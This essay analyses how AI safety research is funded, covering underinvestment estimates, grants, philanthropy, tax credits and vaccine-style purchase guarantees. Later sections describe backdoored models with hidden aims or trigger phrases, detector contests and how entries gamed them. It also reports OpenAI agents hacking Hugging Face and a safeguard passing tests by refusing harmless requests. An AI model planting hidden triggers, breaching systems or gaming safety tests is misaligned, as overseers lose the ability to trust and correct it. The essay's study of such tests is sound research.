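Jones's value of a life allows a simpler test that doesn't need the curve. At $10 million a life, $1 billion is worth 100 lives. The United States has about 340 million people, so an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 3.4 million. If the risk is 1%, that means reducing it by more than one part in 34,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, but it seems fairly easy to achieve for a field that receives around $1 billion a year. The test also leaves out the lives of everyone outside the United States.

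### Other people's lives, and other objections

In his baseline, Jones considers only the benefit to the person paying. When he adds concern for one future generation as large as today's population, the best share to spend rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. Correcting the units lowers the 29.5% to about 5%.

A later extension of Jones's model adds concern for strangers who are alive now, estimated from what countries already spend on life-saving foreign aid. In it, people divide their income between their own consumption, aid and AI safety. Lower AI risk protects about 8 billion people, so even the modest concern implied by aid budgets raises the rough estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 4%. The extension builds on Jones's numbers and may share the problem with units, so the doubling is more informative than the 4%.

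Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even using very low estimates of that risk. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation gives the most that society should pay to remove the risk completely, which no research budget is certain to do.

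*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have. A reader persuaded by this objection can put a lower risk into the model, and the best share to spend then falls quickly.

Jones also doesn't calculate quite what a research funder needs to know. During the pandemic, the "spending" was mostly lost output, and the equivalent for AI might be slower development or stricter security. Even if 1% of GDP were the right amount (about $290 billion a year in the United States), much of it might not go to research. Because Jones counts the benefit to the whole population, his model can't be used to separate the gap among developers from the gap between industry and the public. It mainly concerns the second gap, since most of the value it counts belongs to people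 who don't own AI companies.

### A third of research budgets

Some researchers have proposed a fixed share instead. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In 2023 OpenAI had pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years.

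The one-third figure is still only a recommendation. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of it, although the recommendation covered money rather than computing and used a broader category than safety research. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revived the idea of a minimum share, proposing minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect.

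Gan models what a larger safety share might achieve. A developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator lets it move computing power from customers to safety research until customers have lost 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over 18 months. That would allow a constant safety share of just under 15%, or about 23% of all research computing. If the developer instead does more of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting probability.

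These results rest on the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk and on Gan's assumption that half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing. They show how one could calculate a share, but give little reason to prefer a third over a fifth or a half.

### How much more the field could use

The number of available researchers limits how much safety research funders can pay for. In 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety. About 600 of them did technical research, twice as many as in 2022. New researchers need training and supervision, and experienced supervisors are scarce.

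PierreChuzeville models a scenario, not a forecast, in which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders begin giving on a large scale in 2028. Charitable funding for AI safety would rise from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field could responsibly use only $920 million of it that year. It could not use the full amount until 2033, by which time about $20 billion would have piled up. The delay follows from assumptions about how fast the field can grow. Funders' plans for 2026 already exceed the model's estimate of what the field could use in 2028, though the plans cover a wider range of work.

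Inside companies, computing power may limit safety research more than money does. Gan cites Anthropic's statements that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply and that it buys most of its capacity through multi-year commitments made well in advance. A company that raises its safety team's budget therefore can't get more chips this year and has to take them from customers or from capabilities research. The safety budget understates what the company gives up to do the research.

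Outside researchers need access to models as well as money. They can study models that anyone can download, but only the developer can let them look inside a closed model or test one before release, and it can do so at little cost. Where lack of access holds the research back, more money would mostly pay for work on less relevant models.

The best reply is that AI can now do some of the research. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's own measure, reported by IT之家. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI is already speeding up the company's development work. If the same happens in safety research, a funder could buy computing power instead of waiting years for new researchers to train, and a small team could use a much larger budget.

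But the size of the gain is uncertain. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder notes that the real improvement in productivity is unclear. Someone still has to judge whether an AI system's safety results are right, which is harder when the system itself needs checking. Automation would also speed up capabilities research and increase competition for chips.

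The case that safety research is underfunded is fairly strong, but no one has shown how large the shortfall is. Theory predicts that developers will neglect benefits to outsiders, and an extra billion dollars would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only very slightly. The estimates in percentages of GDP are much weaker, because they depend on guesses about the risk and how far spending can reduce it. The case is also stronger for some kinds of work than for others. If charitable giving does triple in 2026, ordinary grants for outside researchers may soon be less scarce than good supervisors, chips and access to models.

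## How far do government and charitable grants go?

Grants are the standard way to fund research whose benefits spread beyond the people who pay for it. Arrow concluded that society needs a funder not governed by profit and loss, which is in effect an argument for grants. A government or charity can consider a method's value to every developer and to the public, so a large enough grant could close both gaps. In the invented example of the $100 million method, a government could pay for the work and publish the result.

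Grants are a form of push funding, which pays for research effort in advance, whereas a prize pays only for a result. Researchers get paid whether or not the idea works. That suits people who can't finance years of work themselves, but it puts the risk of failure on the funder, who has to judge which projects are promising before the work is done.

Choosing which research to fund is hard, and so is telling who is good at it. Alexander Berger runs the grant maker Coefficient Giving. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he compares much of its giving to venture capital, where perhaps 1% of the bets produce all of a portfolio's value. If alignment research were like that, a fund that made 60 grants would have a 55% chance of no big success, however well it chose.

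### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches serious risks from AI, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, about a fifth.

The other backers include public bodies such as Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. Most of the rest are charities and private funds, such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not listed as backers, though they can use whatever the researchers publish.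 Google DeepMind isn't clearly free riding, because it runs its own safety research fund.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged each on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants refine their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects, about one in 13 applications, won funding, with an average of roughly £450,000 each.

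The winners range widely:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what happens when designers make a system deliberately forget.
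- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

None of these would obviously improve a product next year, so developers seem to have the least reason to fund them.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives individual grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It also offers researchers cloud computing, credits for using commercial models and advice from the institute's alignment team. Ideas that could become businesses can receive investment from private funders. Few universities can afford the computing needed for large experiments. The credits let researchers send requests to closed models but not examine how those models work internally.

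A fund that takes money from developers could end up paying for the research those developers prefer. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence how the fund selects projects and only increases the number of already vetted proposals that can be funded. This promise covers only OpenAI's own money and is not a published rule for all donors, but it is fairly credible because the company joined a process that was already under way.

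Personal ties are harder to remove, because in a field this small few senior experts have no stake in who gets the money. For example, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Bengio as a member of the fund's advisory board, along with a Google DeepMind researcher. A separate moderation board assessed the proposals, so Bengio's seat doesn't show that he had any say in LawZero's grant.

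The sums are small compared with the industry's budgets. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At that rate, its contribution, worth $7.5 million, would cover about 80 minutes of the company's computing.

Grant funding is also unsteady. In February 2026 the British government announced that a second round would open that summer. The institute has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers need more certainty to decide whether to move into alignment, as do universities deciding whether to hire them.

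### Charitable money

Charities can give faster and in larger amounts. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit set up the month before. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Berger called it Coefficient Giving's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. The commitment is more than four times the size of the entire Alignment Project.

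According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the nonprofit gets $108 million as a base and up to $52 million more depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. These conditions concern effort rather than findings, so even the second part is push funding. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up both mathematical theory and experiments on alignment, and it counts evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result. It will pass a small part of the money on to other researchers. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

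The Alignment Project compared hundreds of proposals and funded 60 of them. Coefficient Giving gave one team a lot of money and is, for now, its only funder. If the team is good, this starts the research months earlier and provides enough computing power to work at closer to a developer's pace, but a poor choice would waste far more money. It is too early to tell which approach picks better research.

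Grant makers can also fund research that companies neglect. For example, a $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety covers a topic missing from the company papers Delaney and colleagues collected.

Charitable funding may grow substantially, because shareholders in AI companies have promised a large part of their wealth to charity. The usual projection is that this will add about $40 billion a year to American giving. It assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors would have about $400 billion to give away at mid-2026 valuations, and that they would spend a tenth of it each year. The writer Nan Ransohoff, whose essay popularised the idea, gives a range of $37 billion to $100 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*.

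The assumed speed of giving matters as much as the valuations. American private foundations have to pay out only 5% a year, which would come to $20 billion. The political theorist Rob Reich, who debated Berger at the Asterisk event, pointed out that in earlier waves of philanthropy even the wealthy gave only 1–1.5% a year. That rate would yield $4–6 billion. He also thought donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade might spend unusually fast. Berger considers 10% reasonable but says the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests.

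Most of this money won't go to alignment research. Coefficient Giving, which is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, also funds work on global health and farm animals. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, but Bradley Olson reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that its safety research will continue inside the company, while the fund makes other kinds of giving possible. Even so, 2% of $40 billion would be $800 million a year, about double what charities were expected to give to AI safety in 2027 under PierreChuzeville's stricter definition.

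### When the money comes from AI shares

Some of the groups that receive charitable money also scrutinise AI companies. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models. The company brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger says that this kind of infrastructure clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

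Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A fall in share prices could cut the budgets of the groups that check the companies, and those groups could become reluctant to say anything that might cause a fall.

Anthropic's stock market debut showed the first danger in practice. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company listed on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the 5% promised to its fund is worth $75 billion, compared with $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation discussed a month earlier. Five days after the listing, the shares fell below their IPO price of $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

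A drop of this kind would not necessarily hurt safety groups soon. Most of what Coefficient Giving has given away so far came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook. Donors can also sell AI shares early and move the money into other assets. If the shares collapsed because AI had stopped improving, the world would need less safety research. But if investors lost confidence for some other reason, such as the cost of data centres, while models kept getting more capable, safety budgets would shrink without any fall in risk.

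Some charities remember losing promised grants when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports a reply from Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity. He says grants FTX had already paid could be clawed back because its founder had committed fraud, but donations from legitimately earned shares would be safe even if the whole AI industry crashed. His reply doesn't address donations that charities are counting on but haven't yet received.

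The risk that funding makes recipients less candid is harder to address. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects Anthropic employees' donations to go more to groups whose work makes the company look responsible than to groups such as PauseAI. It also cites an Effective Altruism Forum commenter who predicted that donors from the industry would disproportionately fund charities aligned with their interests. Some evaluators restrict whose money they take. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, accepts no money from AI companies or their executives and says it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Other groups take such money or have published no policy.

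Having several funders also helps, since no single donor can then close a group down. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But having several funders protects a group much less if they all hold AI shares. Tax money is a more reliable safeguard, but governments have so far given less than charities.

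### Does outside money add to what companies spend?

A grant achieves less than it seems to if someone else would have paid for the research anyway. Economists call this crowding out. Alignment grants are too recent to test for it, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small technology firms. Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund those above a cutoff. Firms just above the cutoff should be much like firms just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and increased its patents and revenue. Larger grants at a later stage, of about $1 million, did much less. Howell concluded that the early grants helped by paying for prototypes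 rather than by signaling government approval.

So the grants drew in private money instead of replacing it, and the first dollars had the largest effect. That is a reason to make small awards to new alignment groups, like those at the lower end of the Alignment Project's range. But venture capitalists were ready to invest in a battery or solar firm once its prototype worked. A theorem about deceptive models has no such investors, so alignment work that succeeds on a small grant may need another grant to continue.

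In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) studied industries across OECD countries, and firms in France. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To get around this, the economists used changes in defence research budgets, which mostly follow wars and politics rather than an industry's commercial prospects. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, research that companies paid for themselves rose by about 5%.

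In both studies the public money went to companies, whereas most alignment grants go to universities and nonprofits. The results make complete crowding out unlikely but don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic will react to outside research. Their reaction probably depends on the topic. A grant for better training on human judgments would compete with work that developers already fund heavily, but a grant for multi-agent safety wouldn't replace their spending because they aren't funding that work. OpenAI's reasons for supporting the Alignment Project fit this division. The company says its own teams are best placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders are better placed to explore theory and ideas that don't match any company's plans.

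Grants can also crowd out research by raising researchers' pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay considerably, because most research money goes to salaries and the supply of scientists grows slowly. He calculated that estimates that ignore this could overstate the benefits of research policy by 30–50%. Moretti and colleagues found a smaller problem, since companies in their data hired more research staff. Alignment looks closer to Goolsbee's case, because the field has few researchers and Resolution offers pay well above the norm for universities and nonprofits. If Resolution hires mainly from those places, much of its $160 million will relocate existing research rather than add to it. The field will gain more if Resolution attracts mathematicians and engineers from outside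 AI safety, or if its AI systems can do part of the work.

### Why a tax credit fits badly

A tax credit refunds part of the cost of research that companies choose, so the government avoids the hardest part of giving grants, which is picking projects.

Tax credits increase research. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) studied a 2008 British reform that extended a generous credit to somewhat larger firms, comparing firms just below the new size limit with firms just above it. A 1% fall in the after-tax cost of research led firms to do about 4% more of it, or at least 1.1% more on the most cautious estimate, and patents also rose. These firms were fairly small and probably short of cash, so a frontier developer that can raise billions of dollars may respond less.

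For shared safety research, a credit would also have to be very large. In the example where a $100 million method is worth $40 million to each developer, one company would pay for it alone only if the credit covered more than 60% of the cost. If the method is worth $15 million to each, the credit would have to cover more than 85%. A smaller credit could work if the developers shared the cost, but getting them to share it is the original problem.

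At a rate that high, a lot of money depends on how safety research is defined. A strict rule like Dean and Larsen's would exclude anything that also makes models more capable, so the credit would miss a good deal of valuable work. Under a loose rule, a developer could claim the credit for RLHF, which it would do anyway to sell its product. Tax inspectors would have to decide which experiments qualified, using the company's own descriptions.

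Companies do exploit such definitions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a tax cut for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that about 24% of reported research spending was other spending relabelled as research. Relabelling would probably be worse under a safety credit, because "AI safety" is a much newer and less well understood category than "research". A credit also usually pays whether or not the company publishes, so taxpayers could pay for a method that rivals never see. A grant maker can require publication and refuse proposals that are really product development.

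### Free riding between governments

Governments have the same problem with each other that grants solve among companies. If Britain pays for a safety method, it protects people everywhere, so other countries can wait for Britain to pay. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) expect countries to underinvest for this reason, as they have in tackling climate change and in vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers work at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese universities and elsewhere.

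Free riding is more likely to keep a programme small than to stop it from existing. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, which is the value of fewer than four lives at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. If the project lowered the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 19 million, it would be worth its whole cost to Britain's roughly 69 million people alone. But Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so a government that counts only its own citizens will stop adding money long before the worldwide benefit of spending more falls to the cost.

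Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the most powerful states might act as what Olson called a privileged group, because they have enough at stake to pay for the research even if others don't. The United States is the obvious candidate, with about five times Britain's population and most of the leading developers. The Alignment Project has backing from Canada and Australia, but not from any US government body. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately could worsen the race between them.

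Unlike taxpayers in a textbook example, states have a further reason to hold back. Some safety methods also make AI systems more capable, and others need very capable systems to work. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a government may therefore want to keep such methods from its rivals, even where sharing them would make everyone safer. Joint grants are easiest to arrange for research with little military or commercial value, such as alignment theory. A government might pay the full cost of developing a technique that makes AI agents both safer and much more reliable, and still refuse to publish it.

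## Could the purchase guarantees used for vaccines work for alignment research?

In pull funding, the funder promises money for a result and pays only if someone delivers it, so the researchers bear the risk of failure, unlike with a grant. A prize is the simplest kind of pull funding. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a promise to buy or subsidise a product that doesn't exist yet, or that nobody makes in large enough quantities.

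Pull funding isn't cheaper on average than a grant. Suppose the $100 million research project has only a one in four chance of producing a working method, which would be worth $40 million to the developer that runs it. Before costs, the developer would gain $10 million on average, so it would need a $90 million grant to break even. If the funder paid only on success, the payment would have to be $360 million. The funder would pay it one time in four, so the average cost is again $90 million.

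Purchase guarantees and grants attract different teams. If a grant covered the full $100 million, a team with only a 5% chance of success would take it, but it wouldn't spend $100 million of its own money for a 5% chance of receiving $400 million. Researchers usually know their chances better than a funder does, and a guarantee makes them act on that knowledge. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, count this among the advantages of pull funding, though they want it to supplement grants rather than replace them. A university group can't easily borrow $100 million against a promise of later payment.

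### Why vaccine makers expect a low price

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments (AMCs) in 2004 for diseases such as malaria that mainly affect poor countries. A company that develops a malaria vaccine has to pay for research, trials and a factory before it sells any doses, and its main customers are aid agencies. Once the factory is built, the company is better off selling doses for slightly more than they cost to make than not selling at all. The agencies know this and push the price down. Because the company expects this, it invests too little or nothing. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

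In the model that Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built to analyse AMCs, a donor buys vaccine for a poor country and bargains with a single firm after the firm has invested. The firm adds capacity until:

P(Q) = c + κ/β

Here *P(Q)* is what the donor would pay for the last dose when the factory makes *Q* doses a year. Each dose costs *c* to make, the capacity to make it costs *κ*, and *β* is the firm's share of the gains from bargaining, between 0 and 1. A donor that owned the factory would add capacity until *P(Q)* = *c* + *κ*. If *c* and *κ* are $1 each and the firm expects half the gains, it stops adding capacity when the next dose is worth $3 to the donor, although every dose worth more than $2 is worth making.

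An AMC changes what the firm can expect:

1. Donors put money into a fund that they can't take back, and publish a description of the vaccine they want.
2. Firms decide whether to invest.
3. An independent committee checks whether a finished vaccine fits the description.
4. When a country orders the vaccine and pays a small part of the price, the fund adds a top-up for the firm.
5. After the top-ups run out, the firm has to keep selling at a low price agreed in advance.

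A badly designed fund can achieve nothing. If it pays a fixed top-up per dose until it is empty, a monopolist gains nothing by building a bigger factory. A small factory collects the money more slowly, but the money still in the fund earns interest, so the firm ends up with the same value. Kremer and his co-authors show that it works better to give the firm a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it commits to. The firm then adds capacity until:

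P(Q) = c + κ/β − rF/q̂

*F* is the size of the fund, *r* is the interest rate and *q̂* is the yearly supply the donors are aiming for. In the example, a fund earning $1 of interest a year for each dose in that target would lower the firm's stopping point from $3 to $2.

Research that nobody has done yet needs a less careful design. The firm goes ahead if:

R ≤ π + βF

*R* is the cost of the research and *π* is the profit the firm would expect from the product without the AMC. Even the crude version that fails to get factories built can get the research done if the fund is large enough.

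### The pneumococcal vaccine

Donors tried purchase guarantees for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, according to a 2007 World Health Organization estimate. Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The scheme started in 2009 under Gavi, an organisation that finances vaccines for poor countries.

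Under the terms in Gavi's *How it works*, a manufacturer committed for ten years to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it got the same share of the fund. For example, a firm that promised 50 million doses a year was entitled to $375 million, which it received as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of its doses. It earned $7.00 on those doses and $3.50 on the rest, or about $4.25 on average. The fund paid only the extra $3.50. Gavi contributed $3.3 billion to the cost of the vaccines between 2009 and 2020, more than twice the size of the fund, and the countries made small payments.

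Pfizer and GSK each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year. Supply to the countries in the scheme rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. By 2019 the lowest price was $2.90 a dose, and in 2020 the Serum Institute of India joined at $2.00. The three manufacturers have committed to supply more than 1.65 billion doses through 2029.

By the end of 2019 the vaccine had reached more than 215 million children in Gavi-supported countries. *The fight against pneumonia in five charts* (Joi, 2024), a Gavi article, puts the total at 438 million children by the end of 2023, with an estimated 1.2 million deaths averted. But those figures cover the whole vaccination programme, and some of those children would have got the vaccine without an AMC.

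To estimate how many, Kremer and colleagues compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over roughly the same period without an AMC. For each vaccine they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide, and followed this ratio from the year of the vaccine's launch. The pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster. They then added up, over the years since launch:

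extra children = (pneumococcal ratio − rotavirus ratio) × world pneumococcal coverage × infants in Gavi countries

The advance market commitment (AMC) got the vaccine to 67 million children sooner, which saved more than 12 million years of healthy life. Even if the AMC's entire $1.5 billion went toward reaching those children sooner, it cost about $22 per child.

That figure generously credits the AMC with the whole difference between two vaccines. The three economists had also sat on the expert group that helped design the scheme, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. A final evaluation commissioned by Gavi, which used three other vaccines for comparison, also found faster uptake, but concluded that demand might well have been high anyway because the disease kills so many children. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, an earlier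 review, lists other causes, including a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization that came before the AMC.

### Factories or discovery?

A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price, not a lack of research. Versions that covered the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials when the donors chose pneumococcal disease.

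The evaluations support MSF's view on research. The final report, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), found no evidence that the AMC sped up the development of new vaccines. The manufacturers interviewed didn't credit the AMC with doing so either, and the Serum Institute's vaccine arrived five years later than planned. The clearest innovation was in packaging. Pfizer and GSK developed four-dose vials, which required new formulations and clinical studies and made the vaccine cheaper to deliver.

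The two companies also spent about $500 million expanding production, though they had planned at least part of this before the AMC began. So the scheme probably led them to build production capacity, or to build it sooner, and it provides little evidence about whether a guarantee can produce a discovery.

MSF also objects that Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund and might have accepted less. They probably would have, since both stayed when the price dropped to $2.90. But a donor that offers too little may get no vaccine. In an appendix, Kremer and colleagues calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2.00 if the firms were more than 1.5% likely to refuse the lower price. The threshold rises to 25% if the donor had another very cheap way to save healthy years of life. The same reasoning favours a generous guarantee for any safety method that would prevent far more harm than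 it costs.

### Covid-19 and carbon removal

For Covid-19 vaccines, the US government used push and pull funding together. It gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and trials, then agreed to buy 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. It also paid to build manufacturing capacity before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Pfizer took no American money for development. Under its contract, the government would pay about $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators approved or authorised the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues think this contract was well designed, because the government signed it while much of the investment still lay ahead and tied the money to a fixed quantity.

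Paying in advance for several candidates meant paying for some failures. The government agreed to give Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine that American regulators never authorised. That loss was small compared with the cost of a few more months of the pandemic. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, compare this programme with the pneumococcal scheme and conclude that purchase commitments are promising but need to be combined with other measures. If alignment researchers have only a few years, a funder would have similar reasons to pay several teams at once and also reward the one that succeeds.

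Carbon removal is a closer parallel in one respect, because the buyers don't use what they buy. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey committed $925 million through a company called Frontier to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air by 2030. Frontier pays some young suppliers in advance and signs larger contracts that pay only for tonnes delivered. Everyone benefits from the removal, so Frontier is evidence that companies will sometimes volunteer to pay for a public good. But its larger contracts rely on counting tonnes, which is difficult for some methods, and alignment has no agreed unit to count.

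### Who would buy an alignment method?

Someone has to manufacture every dose of a vaccine, whereas a published alignment method costs almost nothing to copy. So expanding production, the part of the pneumococcal scheme with the best evidence behind it, has little equivalent in alignment. In Kremer and colleagues' model, a simple per-dose AMC for a finished product isn't worth a donor's money when capacity is very cheap. A guarantee for alignment would therefore make sense mainly for methods nobody has invented yet. Kremer and Glennerster originally had this use in mind, but the pilot didn't test it.

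A funder that pays a prize when a method passes a test could end up paying for something that meets the written description but is useless. Kremer and colleagues model this by letting the firm skip the research and deliver a product that fits the contract but does nothing. If the donor alone decides whether to buy, the donor and the firm can both gain by approving the useless product and splitting the money locked in the fund. The fund then gives the firm no reason to do the research, because the firm can collect its share anyway.

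Their solution is to make the receiving country pay part of the price, a copayment they call a "kill switch". A country gets nothing from the fund, so it won't pay even a few cents for a vaccine that doesn't work. The copayment also protects the donor if circumstances change and a good vaccine becomes worthless, as a malaria vaccine would if scientists had already wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

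Frontier developers are the natural buyers of alignment research. Suppose a funder splits the $360 million promise from the earlier example into two parts. The team gets $60 million when its method passes a blind test. It then gets $20 million for each year that a developer uses the method on its new models, for up to five developers and three years, or at most $300 million. Each developer pays $1 million a year of its own money. In return, the team publishes the method and keeps it working on new models for, say, five years, much as vaccine makers promised ten years of supply. The funder would have to promise more if the team doubted that developers would adopt the method.

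The copayment works less well here than it does for vaccines. A developer will pay for a method that makes its product more reliable, but it may refuse one that mainly protects outsiders, however well it works. It might also pay for a weak detector that makes its models look safe. The copayment therefore tests a method's value to developers rather than to the public. A funder concerned about that difference could let regulators or government AI institutes make some of the buying decisions.

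Developers could also cheat in a way that countries could not, by adopting a useless method in exchange for a secret share of the $20 million. The contract would have to ban such payments, and ban developers from collecting the money for methods their own staff invented.

### A test that researchers could pass

A detector for planted faults is one of the easiest targets to describe. The judges ask several outside teams to train models with hidden faults, such as a secret aim or a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour. The test also includes models with no planted faults. Competitors never see any of these models. They submit a detector, and the judges run it on all the models. The judges should be independent of both developers and competitors. They also count false alarms, because a detector that flags every model would catch every fault.

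A test with too few models can pass weak detectors and fail good ones. Suppose a detector has to catch the planted faults in 45 of 50 test models. One that catches 75% of such faults would pass about once in 140 attempts, but if 20 detectors of that quality were entered, the chance of at least one passing would be 13%. A detector that catches 90% would fail almost 40% of the time, which would discourage good teams from investing. With 200 faulty models and a pass mark of 170, the better detector would pass about 99% of the time and the weaker one less than once in 1,000.

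Researchers have already run tests of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could send the model requests but not examine its internals or its training data, did not.

The harder problem is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. In 2024 Anthropic found that very simple detectors could predict almost perfectly when models with planted triggers would misbehave, but cautioned that the planting itself might have made this easy. A team competing for $360 million would have a strong incentive to look for traces of the planting, but those traces wouldn't help anyone find a fault that arose by accident.

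A contest held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023 shows a related failure. The organisers planted trigger phrases in a language model, told competitors what harmful text each trigger produced, and asked them to find the triggers. The best entries contained phrases that produced the harmful text nearly every time, but most of these phrases were not the planted ones. These entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the actual triggers, roughly the same as guessing sentences similar to the examples provided. If the organisers had only checked whether a phrase produced the text, these entries would have seemed to solve the problem.

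Funders can make this kind of success less likely by having different teams plant faults by different methods and keeping at least one method secret until the final test. They can also hold back part of the payment for a few years and cancel it if the detector misses a serious fault that someone later finds in a real model. Delaying payment this way makes it less certain, so funders have to offer more in total to keep researchers interested.

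### Results that nobody can describe in advance

At the other extreme, a funder might want proof that a future model is safe. The judges can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and they have no agreed definition of "safe" to check a proof against. Writing that definition may be most of the research. A mathematician could prove that a system never takes any action on a list, but the list might leave out the actions that turn out to matter.

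The funder could leave the decision to the judges' discretion, but that brings back the hold-up problem. A team that spends five years on a method has to trust that the judges won't then decide it falls short. Kremer and colleagues warn that letting a donor interpret the description too strictly will scare off investment. A more precise description makes the promise easier to believe, but it also encourages teams to build useless products that meet it.

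| Target | What judges could check | How someone could pass without solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A detector for planted faults | How many faults it finds in unseen models | Learn the traces that planting leaves |
| A safeguard against dangerous requests | Whether paid attackers get past it | Refuse many harmless requests too |
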